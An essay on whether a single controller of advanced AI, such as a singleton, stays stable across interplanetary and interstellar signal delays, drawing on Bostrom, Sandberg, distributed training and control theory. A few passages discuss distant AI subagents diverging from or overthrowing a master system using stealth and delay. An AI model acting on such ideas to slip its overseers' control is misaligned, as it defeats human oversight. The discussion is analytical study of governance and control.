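# Can one controller of advanced AI hold over large distances? Signal delay, subagents and distributed governance

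## What does it mean for one controller of AI to be stable over distance?

Companies already run the same AI model in data centres on several continents, and a future advanced system could have parts on the Moon, on Mars or around other stars. Because no message travels faster than light, a controller on Earth, whether a government, a company or an AI, would learn of events near Mars minutes after they happened, and of events in the nearest star system years after. Some writers on the long-term future think one controller could still hold a very large domain together more or less indefinitely. Others expect its distant parts to drift away or revolt, and conclude that many sites should enforce the rules, with none in command of the rest. The delay is ordinary physics, but nearly everything people infer from it about AI is conjecture, because nobody has built a system of that size.

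### Bostrom's singleton

Much of the debate uses the term "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside. It also has effective control over the major features of its domain, which he says include taxation and the allocation of territory.

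Bostrom left open how the agency reaches its decisions. He wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain a great variety of independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nothing else could threaten or thwart. The machine might be hard to notice, because it could guarantee only a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leave its inhabitants alone. Bostrom had sketched a version of this in a mailing-list message of 29 November 1998, for a population of uploads (human minds that run as software). The singleton would arrange their world so that they could not physically harm one another, steal, or forcibly stop others from joining communities of their choice. *Singleton*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion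 has taken place, likewise describes a singleton that allows diverse forms of organisation within strict limits.

Bostrom's definition of a singleton also covers cases with no central controller. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, the values and cultures together would count as an "agency" in his broad sense. So would a moral code whose followers favour one another, so that outsiders gain by adopting it. Someone who argues against singletons and for distributed rules may therefore be recommending something Bostrom would call a singleton.

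Whether something counts as a singleton, in Bostrom's sense, depends partly on distance. One universe could contain several singletons if they were too far apart for any causal contact. But a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. So if one of its colonies stopped taking orders, the government would no longer be a singleton, even if nothing had changed on Earth.

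### Three things that "centralised control" can mean

A system can have a unified mind, shared goals or a single authority without having the other two, but people often conflate the three when they argue about central control of AI.

A unified mind is a system whose parts exchange information fast enough to form one set of beliefs and decisions. Suppose ten rival companies each run one AI in one building. Each AI is a unified mind, but the ten pursue different goals and no common authority governs them.

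Separate agents share goals when they pursue the same ends without being one mind. Two probes might leave Earth with identical software and missions, one towards Alpha Centauri and one in the opposite direction. After a few years their goals can still match, even though neither has up-to-date knowledge of what the other has seen or decided, and no authority can discipline either of them.

A single authority is one body whose rules hold everywhere, regardless of who lives under them. In a liberal democratic state, for example, millions of people with conflicting goals live under one body of law.

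Bostrom (1998) wrote in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming* that a singleton "does not imply a unity of mind"; it could have one mind or contain many independent ones. He instead tied the concept to global efficiency, in the sense that a singleton would avoid a wasteful race to grab resources in space. He said the hypothesis did not specify what the efficiency was for.

Delay affects a unified mind, shared goals and an authority very differently. Keith Henson, in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, argues that a very large computing mind cannot "be of one mind" if much of it is unaware of the current situation. This is a serious objection to a unified mind but a much weaker one to shared goals, which two copies of a program could in principle keep for a long time without communicating. An authority falls somewhere between, since it needs messages when its rules change or when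 a breach is too large for its local enforcers to handle. Showing that no single mind could span the galaxy would therefore not rule out most of Bostrom's examples.

### Stability, and how long the signals take

A controller is stable over a given period if it ends the period still in control of its domain and still pursuing its original goals, despite error, rebellion and outside shocks. Error covers faulty copying and mistaken beliefs. Rebellion means that some part of the system breaks with the centre. Outside shocks include natural disasters and attacks by rivals.

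The definition requires a controller to keep both its control and its goals, because it can lose one without the other. A dynasty can keep its throne by giving up everything its founder stood for, and a government in exile may keep its goals after losing control. Wolf Tivy's essay *God Hates Singletons* (Palladium, 2023) similarly distinguishes an AI's keeping its original goals from its remaining a single agent. Its example is one AI whose western and eastern data centres end up in armed disagreement.

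The period depends partly on the distances. The delays below are minimums, calculated by dividing distance by the speed of light in a vacuum. Real networks are slower because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre and relays add further delay.

| Distance | One-way delay | Report and reply |
|---|---|---|
| Across a data centre (about 300 metres) | 1 microsecond | 2 microseconds |
| To the far side of the Earth (20,000 km along the surface) | 0.07 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
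| To the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| To Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes |
| To Alpha Centauri | 4.4 years | 8.8 years |
| Across the galaxy | about 100,000 years | about 200,000 years |

Geometry can make communication worse than the table suggests. *From territorial scale to distributed agency*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that contact with equipment near the Moon can fail altogether when no relay is in place. People often propose quantum entanglement as a way round the light-speed limit, but it can't be used to send messages.

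Whether a delay counts as long depends on how fast things change at either end. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* observes that trading machines cannot usefully communicate with equally fast machines more than a few kilometres away, because the market at one end changes before news of it reaches the other. Light covers that distance in tens of microseconds at most. People have put up with much longer delays. Henson notes that Magellan's expedition of 1519 to 1522 was out of touch for three years, not far from the time a one-way message to Alpha Centauri would take. He also thinks the Roman Empire broke up partly because its communications failed, though he is unsure how far such cases apply to much faster minds.

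Bostrom suggested that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. *Until the stars burn out*, a LessWrong post about lock-in (a state of the world that later generations cannot easily change), explains that this is a demanding standard because even a tiny yearly chance of ending adds up. If that chance is a constant *k*, the expected lifetime is 1/*k* years, and the probability of lasting *n* years is (1 − *k*)ⁿ. A controller with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of ending has an expected lifetime of a million years and about a 90% chance of lasting long enough for one message to cross the galaxy, but practically no chance of lasting a hundred million years.

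This arithmetic assumes that *k* is constant. If a controller became steadily harder to overthrow, its yearly risk could fall fast enough for the total to stay small however long one waited. The arithmetic therefore does not rule out Bostrom's possibility, but he would have to show that the risk falls that fast. The research organisation Forethought also takes very long persistence seriously. Its paper *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence, and the widespread settlement of space, among developments that could have extremely persistent effects, though without great confidence that they will happen. Forethought's *AGI and lock in* gives the eventual end of accessible resources and physical disruptions on the scale of the universe as outer limits on persistence, though Forethought knows of no such disruptions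 that standard cosmology predicts.

Stability over distance is better measured in exchanges than in years, where an exchange is a report reaching the centre and an answer coming back. A century allows more than a million exchanges with Mars, about eleven with Alpha Centauri, and one two-thousandth of an exchange across the galaxy. If a galactic government had met no disobedience from its far edge after a hundred years, it would have learned nothing, because no order would have arrived there yet. A fair test has to cover many exchanges, so decades are ample for Mars, but the nearest stars need centuries and a galaxy needs millions of years.

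### The argument from delay

The case against a single controller, and for spreading governance out, has five steps.

1. Signal delay prevents a centre from making decisions for distant parts.
2. Distant parts must therefore decide for themselves.
3. Parts that decide for themselves either diverge from the centre's goals or have to be coerced.
4. A single controller over large distances is therefore unstable or oppressive.
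5. Governance should therefore be distributed.

These ideas developed over almost thirty years. Several come from the Extropians mailing list, where technological optimists discussed the far future in the 1990s. In October 1998 Mark Grant asked on the list how fast a brain the size of Jupiter could think if light took nearly a second to cross it. In *Re: Lilliputian Posthumians*, den Otter (1998) proposed that such a brain run its "essential self" on a small part of its mass. The next month Anders Sandberg, who later calculated physical limits on the size of such minds, questioned the singleton hypothesis, the claim that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. In *Re: singleton and memetics* (1998), he saw no reason to think it likelier than a "multitude hypothesis" of exponentially many diverging entities. Bostrom replied to critics on the list in the same weeks, and in his 2005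 paper he judged the singleton hypothesis more likely true than not. A 2010 exchange on LessWrong connected delay with the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting a delegate to serve the person who delegated. One commenter compared an AI's distant subagents, parts that choose their own actions to pursue a delegated goal, to military units, which fight better when they don't have to wait for orders but may then depart from the plan. Essays published between 2023 and 2026, including Tivy's, developed such doubts into a general case against singletons.

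Each step can fail separately, and the doubts compound. A reader who gave each step a four-in-five chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones were, would give the conclusion about a one-in-three chance.

Delay may slow central decisions without preventing them. Discussing very fast computing with Sandberg in *Re: Tipler's Conjectures*, Lee Corbin (2001) held that horizons would come to separate any two centres of thought. Sandberg answered that this kind of horizon was "essentially a question of economics", since anyone who waited long enough would get the news. A ruling on who may settle which planet can probably wait nine years, but a response to an attack cannot. How much the centre loses therefore depends on which decisions it has to make. A minimal enforcer makes few urgent decisions that its local machinery could not handle by rule.

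That is also relevant to whether distant parts must decide for themselves. Some could follow fixed instructions, but they would cope badly with surprises. The participants in the 2010 exchange disagreed about whether a controller would accept this drawback. One thought it might, if the alternative was to lose its position permanently.

*Rogue ASI Can’t Stay Aligned to Itself*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence, argues that agents could use stealth and communication delays to overthrow a master system before it could physically react. One reply is that the master could send out accurate copies of itself, which would share its goals from the start. The counterargument is that different surroundings would give even the copies slightly competing interests. Neither side has any data. Independence also need not lead to divergence or coercion, because the parts could cooperate when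 it benefits them, which is how Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code would work.

A controller that occasionally loses territory to rebellion may still be stable by most standards. The person who proposed the copies expected a defector to end up controlling one solar system, surrounded by loyalists. Coercive arrangements also vary widely in what they forbid. Bostrom's arrangement for uploads rules out force and theft but little else. Peter McCluskey, to whom Bostrom was replying, had called the idea a "noncoercive world government" and suspected that the phrase sounded odd because the idea had a real difficulty.

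Even if a single controller would be unstable or oppressive, it does not follow that governance *should* be distributed, because the alternative could be worse. Bostrom favours a good singleton largely because it could stop arms races and a ruinous race to colonise space, which many independent powers might be unable to do. The proposed alternative is infrastructurally distributed governance, in which rule enforcement is built into hardware, software and networks at many sites, and no site commands the others. Those sites would have to agree on rules and repair faults over the same slow links. If a single controller fell apart without such a system in place, the result would be closer to Sandberg's multitude, in which nobody enforces common rules.

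## How far apart can the parts of one mind be?

Since a delay is long or short only relative to how fast things change at either end, the possible size of a unified mind depends on how fast its parts work. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, expressed this as a ratio, which he called *S*:

*S* = length / (signal speed × step time)

The signal delay is the system's length divided by the signal speed, so *S* is the delay ratio, the number of steps a part completes while one message crosses the system. If the ratio is far below 1, the parts can always work from each other's latest results. If it is a million, each part must either take a million steps on old information or stop and wait.

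Sandberg's ratio for the human brain is about 1, based on a length of 0.1 metres, a nerve-signal speed of 100 metres a second and a step time of a thousandth of a second. A microprocessor of 1999 had a ratio between 0.001 and 0.01, so its parts rarely waited for one another, and the internet had a ratio of about 3. The internet figure is the least reliable because it depends on what counts as a step. Light crosses the 1,000 km he assumed in about 3 milliseconds, so his ratio implies steps of about a millisecond. If the steps are instead the nanosecond cycles of the processors at either end, the ratio is about 3 million.

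Sandberg's later blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* puts the ratio of signal delay to processing time at 0.1 to 10 for the brain and about 0.3 for a microprocessor. Faster hardware raises this ratio because signals cannot speed up as much. Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) estimated that computers still switched about 100,000 times more slowly than ordinary matter allows, whereas communication had essentially reached its limit. Sending optical fibre signals at the full speed of light would gain only about 40%.

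### How slowly a large mind has to think

A human mind acts as a whole over a few hundred milliseconds. From this, Sandberg calculated that a human-like mind running as software at normal speed could extend over about 30,000 km before delays began to slow it. Light travels that far in a tenth of a second. Delay would therefore not stop such a mind from occupying data centres on every continent. Adding a part on the Moon would slow it about thirteenfold.

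The blog post gives a general bound. A signal takes 2*R*/*c* to cross a sphere of radius *R*, where *c* is the speed of light. To keep the delay ratio near 1, that time must not exceed the step time *t*, so:

*R* < *tc*/2

If one part has to ask another for something and wait for the answer, the limit on the radius falls to *tc*/4. A planet-sized system with a radius of 6,000 km needs steps of at least 0.04 seconds, so it can take at most 25 a second, or about 12 if every step needs a reply. With nanosecond steps and no replies, the radius can be at most 15 centimetres.

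Over larger distances the slowdown becomes severe. Light takes about 500 seconds to travel one astronomical unit, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. If a mind has two parts that far apart and cannot complete a thought until each part has received a signal from the other, it thinks about 5,000 times slower than a mind that integrates its information in 0.1 seconds. A decision that takes the small mind one second takes the large one nearly an hour and a half, and a day's deliberation takes almost fourteen years. The large mind is physically possible, but it could not respond as a whole to anything that changes within minutes. A mind that spanned the galaxy and worked the same way would have completed about three of these exchanges since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

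Sandberg's 1999 paper also describes imaginary machines whose parts switch in a picosecond, a trillionth of a second. "Zeus" is a nearly solid, diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 km. "Uranos" is a swarm of orbiting structures that encloses a Sun-like star at a distance of one astronomical unit.

| System | Typical signal delay | Step time | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond | 1 |
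| Internet, on Sandberg's assumptions | 3 milliseconds | about 1 millisecond | 3 |
| Zeus | 0.04 seconds | 1 picosecond | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Uranos | 660 seconds | 1 picosecond | 7 × 10¹⁴ |

A third machine, "Chronos", is a sphere of quark matter only about 100 km in radius. It has the highest ratio, on the order of 10²⁰, because its parts work at the speed of nuclear reactions.

### Why the parts cannot simply sit closer together

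Shrinking a machine shortens its delays but makes it harder to cool. The heat it produces grows with its volume, whereas the heat it can radiate grows only with its surface. For a sphere that cools by radiation alone, the largest possible radius is:

*R* = 3*σT*⁴/*P*

Here *T* is the highest temperature the material can stand, *P* is the heat produced per cubic metre, and *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiated heat. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* applies the formula at 3,600 kelvin, roughly where the toughest molecular materials melt. At that temperature, a computer producing 100 watts per cubic centimetre could have a radius of 29 centimetres, and one with the heat output of brain tissue could reach 2 km. These limits are generous, because nanoscale machinery may begin to fail at 600 kelvin, according to the 1999 paper. At 600 kelvin, the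 29-centimetre radius would fall to about a fifth of a millimetre.

Pumping coolant through the machine raises the limit, but the pipes take up space. In a sphere of 1 km radius built from a proposed kind of low-power circuit and running at full speed, the pipes would leave less than 1% of the volume for computing. Slowing the circuits down works much better, because their heat output falls faster than their speed. Running at about 3% of full speed cuts the heat by a factor of 1,000, so the computing part can fill 86% of the same sphere.

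With passive cooling, the same slowdown lets the largest possible sphere grow from 470 metres in radius to 470 km. Its volume rises a billionfold, so it does about 32 million times as much computing despite its slower parts. But distances grow 1,000 times while each step takes only 32 times as long, so the delay ratio across the machine is 32 times higher. The larger machine is therefore less unified, and if both spheres are divided into regions just small enough to stay synchronised, it contains about 32,000 times as many.

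Sandberg's imaginary machines differ in the same way. Erasing a bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, so a machine that can shed more heat can erase more bits. He wrote that Uranos could erase 10²² times as many as Zeus, but his own figures for the two machines give a factor of about 3 × 10¹³. However, the average delay in Uranos is some 16,000 times longer than in Zeus.

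Wiring also makes a large mind harder to build. Sandberg gave each of Zeus's processing nodes about 100 links, and one in a hundred of these ran to a distant part of the sphere. These few long links would fill more than 99.9% of the volume, while the nodes would form an outer layer 1,350 metres thick. The problem worsens with size, because a larger sphere has more long links and each one is longer. Gravity also limits size, because a solid diamond sphere with a radius much above 9,760 km would crush its own chemical bonds.

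In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, a message to the Extropians list, Bradbury (1999) dismissed the solid planet-sized computer as obsolete because it would melt if it tried to use a star's full power. He proposed nested shells around the star, each running on the waste heat of the shell inside it. He accepted that a compact machine might be quickest for a limited set of problems, but recommended the shells for the largest problems and the largest minds. Judged by the delay ratio, however, "largest mind" is an awkward description of a structure in which signals take minutes to travel between parts.

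### One slow mind or many fast ones

Sandberg conjectured that a hierarchy with more levels than the human brain's could support much larger minds that stayed unified at the top. He pointed out that people react quickly although their brains as a whole are slow, because low-level systems handle most perception and behaviour on their own and slower, higher-level systems regulate them. In a much larger mind, the highest level would be very slow but would hardly notice, since most of the work would happen below it. His blog post extends the idea to a civilisation of fast minds, which as a whole might find that the universe moves at a convenient pace, even though it would seem frozen to each member.

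Adam Ford has also written about how light speed limits large minds, but he concludes the opposite, that such a system must split.

Much depends on how much thinking the local modules do between messages from the top. This is a more useful measure than the number of steps they complete. In a brain, a few hundred neural steps pass while the whole forms a response, whereas a module in Uranos would complete hundreds of trillions. But a simple controller might run through trillions of steps without deciding anything of interest. If two modules one astronomical unit apart both think at human speed, each is on its own for about eight minutes before the other's message arrives. If they think a million times faster, each does sixteen years' worth of thinking in that time. It would be odd to say that they had one set of beliefs and decisions throughout. Sandberg's hierarchy therefore seems plausible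 for slow or simple modules, and Ford's split for fast and intelligent ones.

Sandberg's evidence from the brain is also weaker than it looks. He observed that people experience themselves as unitary despite their internal delays, even after losing the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two halves. But he also noted that the conscious mind takes credit for actions that lower levels began several hundred milliseconds earlier. If the feeling of unity is partly a mistake in humans, a very large mind could have the same feeling while its parts decided separately. The delay ratio also does not settle whether capable modules would keep serving the top level, because that is a matter of delegation.

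### The machines that share one AI model

Engineers already run into the delay ratio when they train large AI models. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how the model responds. Thousands of chips usually synchronise their weights after every step. According to *Agora* (2026), this method assumes delays of a few microseconds and links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second. Light in fibre travels about a kilometre in five microseconds, so the chips are normally in the same building or on the same campus.

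The same limit applies to data centres in orbit. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google design in which 81 satellites fly within a radius of 1 km to keep their links fast. Light crosses that cluster in about seven microseconds. Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025) reports Google's conclusion that fundamental physics does not rule the idea out, though engineering problems such as heat removal remain. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a review of the field, also describes heat, energy and radiation as conditions that shape the design.

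Companies have begun to act on such plans. In October, *Could AI data centers run in space?* (Barrett, 2026) reported that Google had just sent its AI chips into orbit for a first test. In late November, the US government authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites for data centres (Digital Journal, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*, 2026). NVIDIA then announced a computing platform for SpaceX's Starmind satellites (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026). Satellites on opposite sides of a low orbit would be about 0.07 seconds apart, which is close enough for Sandberg's human-speed mind but about ten thousand times too far for ordinary training. The Google study presents a design, so it includes no measured cost of training in orbit.

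On the ground, engineers have got round the limit by lengthening the step. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which researchers led by Arthur Douillard introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Each site receives a copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for many steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site reports how far its weights have moved.
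4. The system averages these changes, updates a shared set of weights and sends it back to every site for the next round.

Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) note in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* that DiLoCo tolerates delays of several seconds per exchange. By that measure even the Moon is close enough, since a report and reply would take 2.6 seconds, but nobody has tried it over that distance, and moving the data could be a bigger problem than the delay.

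In 2024, up to 14 groups of machines around the world trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, and data volume was a larger problem than distance. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) cites an average of 8.3 minutes of synchronising for every 38 minutes of computing, so the machines spent about 18% of their time exchanging updates. A signal can reach the far side of the Earth in about a tenth of a second, so distance accounted for almost none of that time. Later systems compress the updates much more heavily. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers' machines trained over ordinary internet links, with results broadly competitive with those of centrally trained models of similar size.

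Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports the most detailed comparison with conventional training. It describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four regions of the United States, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. In a separate test with Google's Gemma 4 models, the new method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training. In simulations across eight data centres, it needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, against 198 for the conventional method. Sites thousands of kilometres apart can evidently train one model together with little loss of quality.

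Training can continue across separate sites if they give up constant agreement. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) compares training to a distributed database, which must either stop when links fail or let its parts hold different versions of the data. Conventional training stops, while the new method lets each site continue with its own version of the model and a central synchroniser merges whatever updates have arrived. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, the new method kept the machines doing useful work 88% of the time, against 58% for the better of two conventional methods.

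One of the team's experiments, using eight groups of chips that ran at different speeds, shows that merging too early can make a model worse. When the synchroniser waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. When it went ahead as soon as any one group had reported, the chips were never idle, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting slightly longer, so that more groups could report, raised the score to 37.0 and still left no chip idle. This short wait was enough because the groups were already nearly in step.

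Copies also drift if the merging is inexact. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites that exchanged updates through a hub over long-distance fibre. Missing 2% of the exchanges did no clear harm. But when transmission errors gave each site a slightly different version of the same update, the model's error rose from 0.8% above that of a perfect link after 40 rounds to 28.6% above it after 640. Sending every site an exact copy of the shared weights every ten rounds cut the excess to 0.9%. The simulated model had only 22,000 parameters, so these percentages may not carry over to large models. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) warns that training may become unstable if the exchanges that reset disagreement between copies fail, and proposes partial exchanges that keep disagreement low without a global reset.

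None of these systems is a unified mind spread over a continent. Joint training doesn't require any site to hold the whole model. For *Agora*, 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days, and the system split the weights so that no participant ever had all of them. Training also leaves the sites very little to decide. Every copy is trained to reduce the same measure of error on data assigned to it, and is then updated with whatever weights come back. A synchroniser can average weights because they are numbers, but it can't average conflicting actions, such as one site selling a piece of land while another was promising to keep it.

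Most copies of a model stop merging after training. A company can run thousands of them from identical weights, each with different instructions and information. Two copies in neighbouring buildings, a few microseconds apart, can give contradictory advice on the same question because nothing in the system makes them compare answers.

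## Can a distant centre correct trouble before it grows?

When two copies of a model contradict each other, someone who sees both answers can correct one of them. A centre that governs distant sites would do this on a larger scale by receiving reports, deciding on remedies and sending them back. Engineers call this feedback control. Over long distances, the trouble can keep growing while the report and the remedy are travelling.

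### A growing problem and a late remedy

In the simplest model, *x* is the size of a deviation from what the centre wants, such as the number of machines running faulty software. Left alone, *x* grows at a rate *a*, so it doubles every 0.69/*a*. The centre applies a correction of strength *k*, in proportion to the deviation it saw a time *T* ago. This total delay *T* covers the report's journey, the decision and the remedy's journey:

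d*x*/d*t* = *a* *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t* − *T*)

Without any delay, the deviation would shrink whenever *k* was larger than *a*. With a delay, the centre is responding to an old value. If *x* changes slowly, the old value is roughly *x*(*t*) − *T* d*x*/d*t*, and substituting this into the equation gives:

d*x*/d*t* ≈ −*x*(*t*) (*k* − *a*) / (1 − *kT*)

The deviation therefore shrinks only if *k* is larger than *a* but smaller than 1/*T*. A weaker correction can't stop the growth, and a much stronger one overshoots because the centre keeps pushing against a deviation that is already gone, so the system swings further each time. A suitable *k* exists only if *aT* is below 1, so the total delay must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times.

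The substitution is approximate, but the limit is exact. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, use a textbook theorem to show that a correction of strength *k* works only while:

*T* < arccos(*a*/*k*) / √(*k*² − *a*²)

The right-hand side is below 1/*a* for every *k* strong enough to stop the growth, and it falls as *k* rises. If the correction is 10% stronger than the growth rate, it works with a delay of up to 1.35 doubling times. The limit falls to 0.87 doubling times if the correction is twice as strong as the growth rate, and to 0.21 if it is ten times as strong. A distant centre that responds more strongly to bad news is therefore more likely to make things worse.

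Multiplying the delay by 0.69 gives the fastest doubling that such a centre could correct at each distance, if it took no time at all to decide:

| Distance from the centre | Report and reply | Fastest correctable doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Far side of the Earth | 0.13 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Moon | 2.6 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Mars | 6 to 44 minutes | 4 to 30 minutes |
| Alpha Centauri | 8.7 years | 6 years |
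| Across the galaxy | about 200,000 years | about 140,000 years |

Suppose a rebel faction at Alpha Centauri doubles its share of the colony's machinery every year. If it holds 0.1% when a report leaves for Earth, it will hold over 40%, more than 400 times as much, by the time Earth's response arrives. A response sized for 0.1% would then be useless.

The other case is a software fault on Mars that doubles every minute. Even when Mars is closest, the fault grows 64-fold before Earth's correction arrives. Starting from a single machine, it could reach a million in 20 minutes, and a report and reply usually take longer than that. The equation no longer applies once the fault has nothing left to infect. Earth could not have contained the fault, but it could still help to rebuild if the damage was reversible.

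A controller does somewhat better if it uses the history of past reports and corrections as well as the latest report. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) cites a proof by earlier researchers that this raises the limit for a deviation of this simple kind from 1/*a* to 2/*a*, or about 2.9 doubling times. The higher limit applies to a linear controller that has to cope with every delay from zero up to the maximum. Neither invented case falls within this limit.

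Many deviations don't compound, and delay does much less harm in these cases. *WheelCon* (2018), a paper on a steering game for studying human control, includes a model in which errors accumulate but do not multiply. If disturbances push the system off course by at most one unit per time step, the best possible controller keeps the worst error down to one unit for each time step of delay. On this model, a colony's accounts at Alpha Centauri that drifted by at most 1% a year would never be more than about 9% out, because a signal takes almost nine years to make the round trip. Whether a centre is too far away therefore depends on whether the trouble it faces compounds. Copying errors in an archive might not, whereas self-replicating software and recruitment by rebels clearly can.

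### Forecasting instead of reacting

The limits of 1/*a* and 2/*a* do not apply to a centre that knows the delay exactly and can predict what will have happened by the time its orders arrive. Kunisch and Rodrigues design a controller of this type. It repeats three steps:

1. It estimates the present state of the system from its sensors.
2. It uses a model to run that estimate forward by the length of the delay, including the effect of corrections already on their way.
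3. It sends the correction that suits the predicted state.

A distant centre has to partly predict even the system's present state, because sensor readings are old when they arrive. With a perfect model, perfect measurements and no unexpected disturbances, it could in principle stabilise the system at any delay.

But the prediction also magnifies errors. In the Alpha Centauri case, the forecast multiplies the faction's reported share by more than 400. If Earth believes the faction held 0.1% of the machinery, it prepares for about 43%. If the true figure was 0.15%, the faction will have about 64% by then. Most inspectors would miss an error that small, but it would leave Earth with a remedy designed for a minority when the faction holds a majority.

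No controller can avoid this magnification. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) shows that the worst-case amplification of measurement noise is at least e^(*aT*). The paper uses the example of a person balancing a stick on one hand. A short stick is harder to balance than a long one because it falls faster, so its lean grows more during the person's reaction time, which the paper takes to be 0.3 seconds. By the paper's formula, noise grows at least 2.6-fold with a light stick 1.5 metres long and more than sixfold with one of 40 centimetres. For trouble at Alpha Centauri that doubles every year, the factor is again more than 400.

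Forecasting also can't help with a shock that the model did not predict. If a new faction appears the day after a report leaves, Earth's first response arrives 8.7 years later, however good the model is. Advance warning does help when it is available. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures...* (Nakahira, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a study of how people ride mountain bikes, subtracts the warning time from the delay. Slow nerves don't hinder a rider who sees a bend early enough, but a hidden bump gives no such warning. Earth could likewise send instructions years ahead of a ship's scheduled arrival, though not ahead of a surprise attack.

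Riders deal with bumps by reflex. Nakahira and colleagues had people steer along a winding trail on a screen while a motor jolted the wheel. When people faced both bends and jolts, their error was about the sum of their errors with each alone, which suggests that slow planning and fast reflexes worked largely independently. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) describes this layering of accurate but delayed planning over quick but crude reflexes as optimal for its simplified model of the task.

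A distant centre could copy the arrangement by setting the course itself and placing a local controller, such as a monitor in each settlement, to deal with sudden trouble. That cuts *T* from years to seconds. But a reflex responds only to what its designer anticipated. Sandberg made this point in his 2018 paper about the circuit-breakers that halt stock trading, which stop the events their rules describe and may let through anything else. To cope with unfamiliar trouble, the local controller needs its own judgement, and the centre then has to worry about how the controller will use it.

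### Wait, or act on old news

In January 1815, British and American armies fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after their negotiators signed a peace treaty at Ghent. Neither commander knew about the treaty. Each could either wait for news from Europe, and risk losing the city or the campaign, or act on the latest information he had.

Computer scientists have proved that this dilemma is unavoidable for a certain kind of shared record. In 2000 Eric Brewer proposed that a networked service can't guarantee all of the following three properties:

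- **Consistency:** every site answers as if there were a single, up-to-date copy of the record.
- **Availability:** every request eventually gets an answer.
- **Partition tolerance:** the service keeps working when sites lose contact with one another.

Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a formal version, now known as the CAP theorem, in 2002. Lynch (2025) recalls in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* that they required every operation to finish even if messages were lost.

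The proof is short. Suppose the Earth office of a land registry awards a plot on Mars to either Ann or Ben, but the link fails before the news reaches the Mars office. Someone then asks the Mars office who owns the plot. It can answer and risk naming the wrong person, or it can wait for the link to return and be unavailable until then. No software at the Mars office can remove this problem, because the office has no information about which of them won.

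Gilbert and Lynch point out in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* that if a site has to answer before a message arrives, the delay has the same effect as losing the message. By that standard, Mars is out of contact for several minutes at a time even when all the equipment works.

Lee, Bateni and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem*, turned this into a sum. They measure inconsistency as the time for which two sites may disagree about the record, and unavailability as the time a user waits for an answer. If local processing takes no time, then:

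waiting time ≥ signal delay − permitted disagreement

If a registry at Alpha Centauri had to account for every claim lodged on Earth up to the moment of a request, it would have to wait 4.4 years to answer. If it could ignore the most recent year of Earth's claims, it would wait 3.4 years. It could answer at once only if it used records 4.4 years old. If the signal delay is infinite, either the wait or the age of the records must be infinite too, which gives the original theorem.

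Lee and colleagues also note that widely separated events may have no physical order. Light takes about 32 milliseconds to travel between London and Singapore, so if users in the two cities post messages 10 milliseconds apart, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which came first. For Earth and Alpha Centauri, the same is true of events less than 4.4 years apart. "First come, first served" would therefore need a convention, such as comparing the timestamps of synchronised clocks, and each office would still have to wait for the other's claims to arrive.

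*A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) argues that engineers often draw conclusions the theorem doesn't support, and recommends asking how sensitive each operation is to network delay. Some operations aren't sensitive at all. Gilbert and Lynch give the example of a service that returns the first 100 decimal places of π, which every site can do correctly without contacting the others. Similarly, each settlement could apply a fixed constitution to purely local facts without contacting the others.

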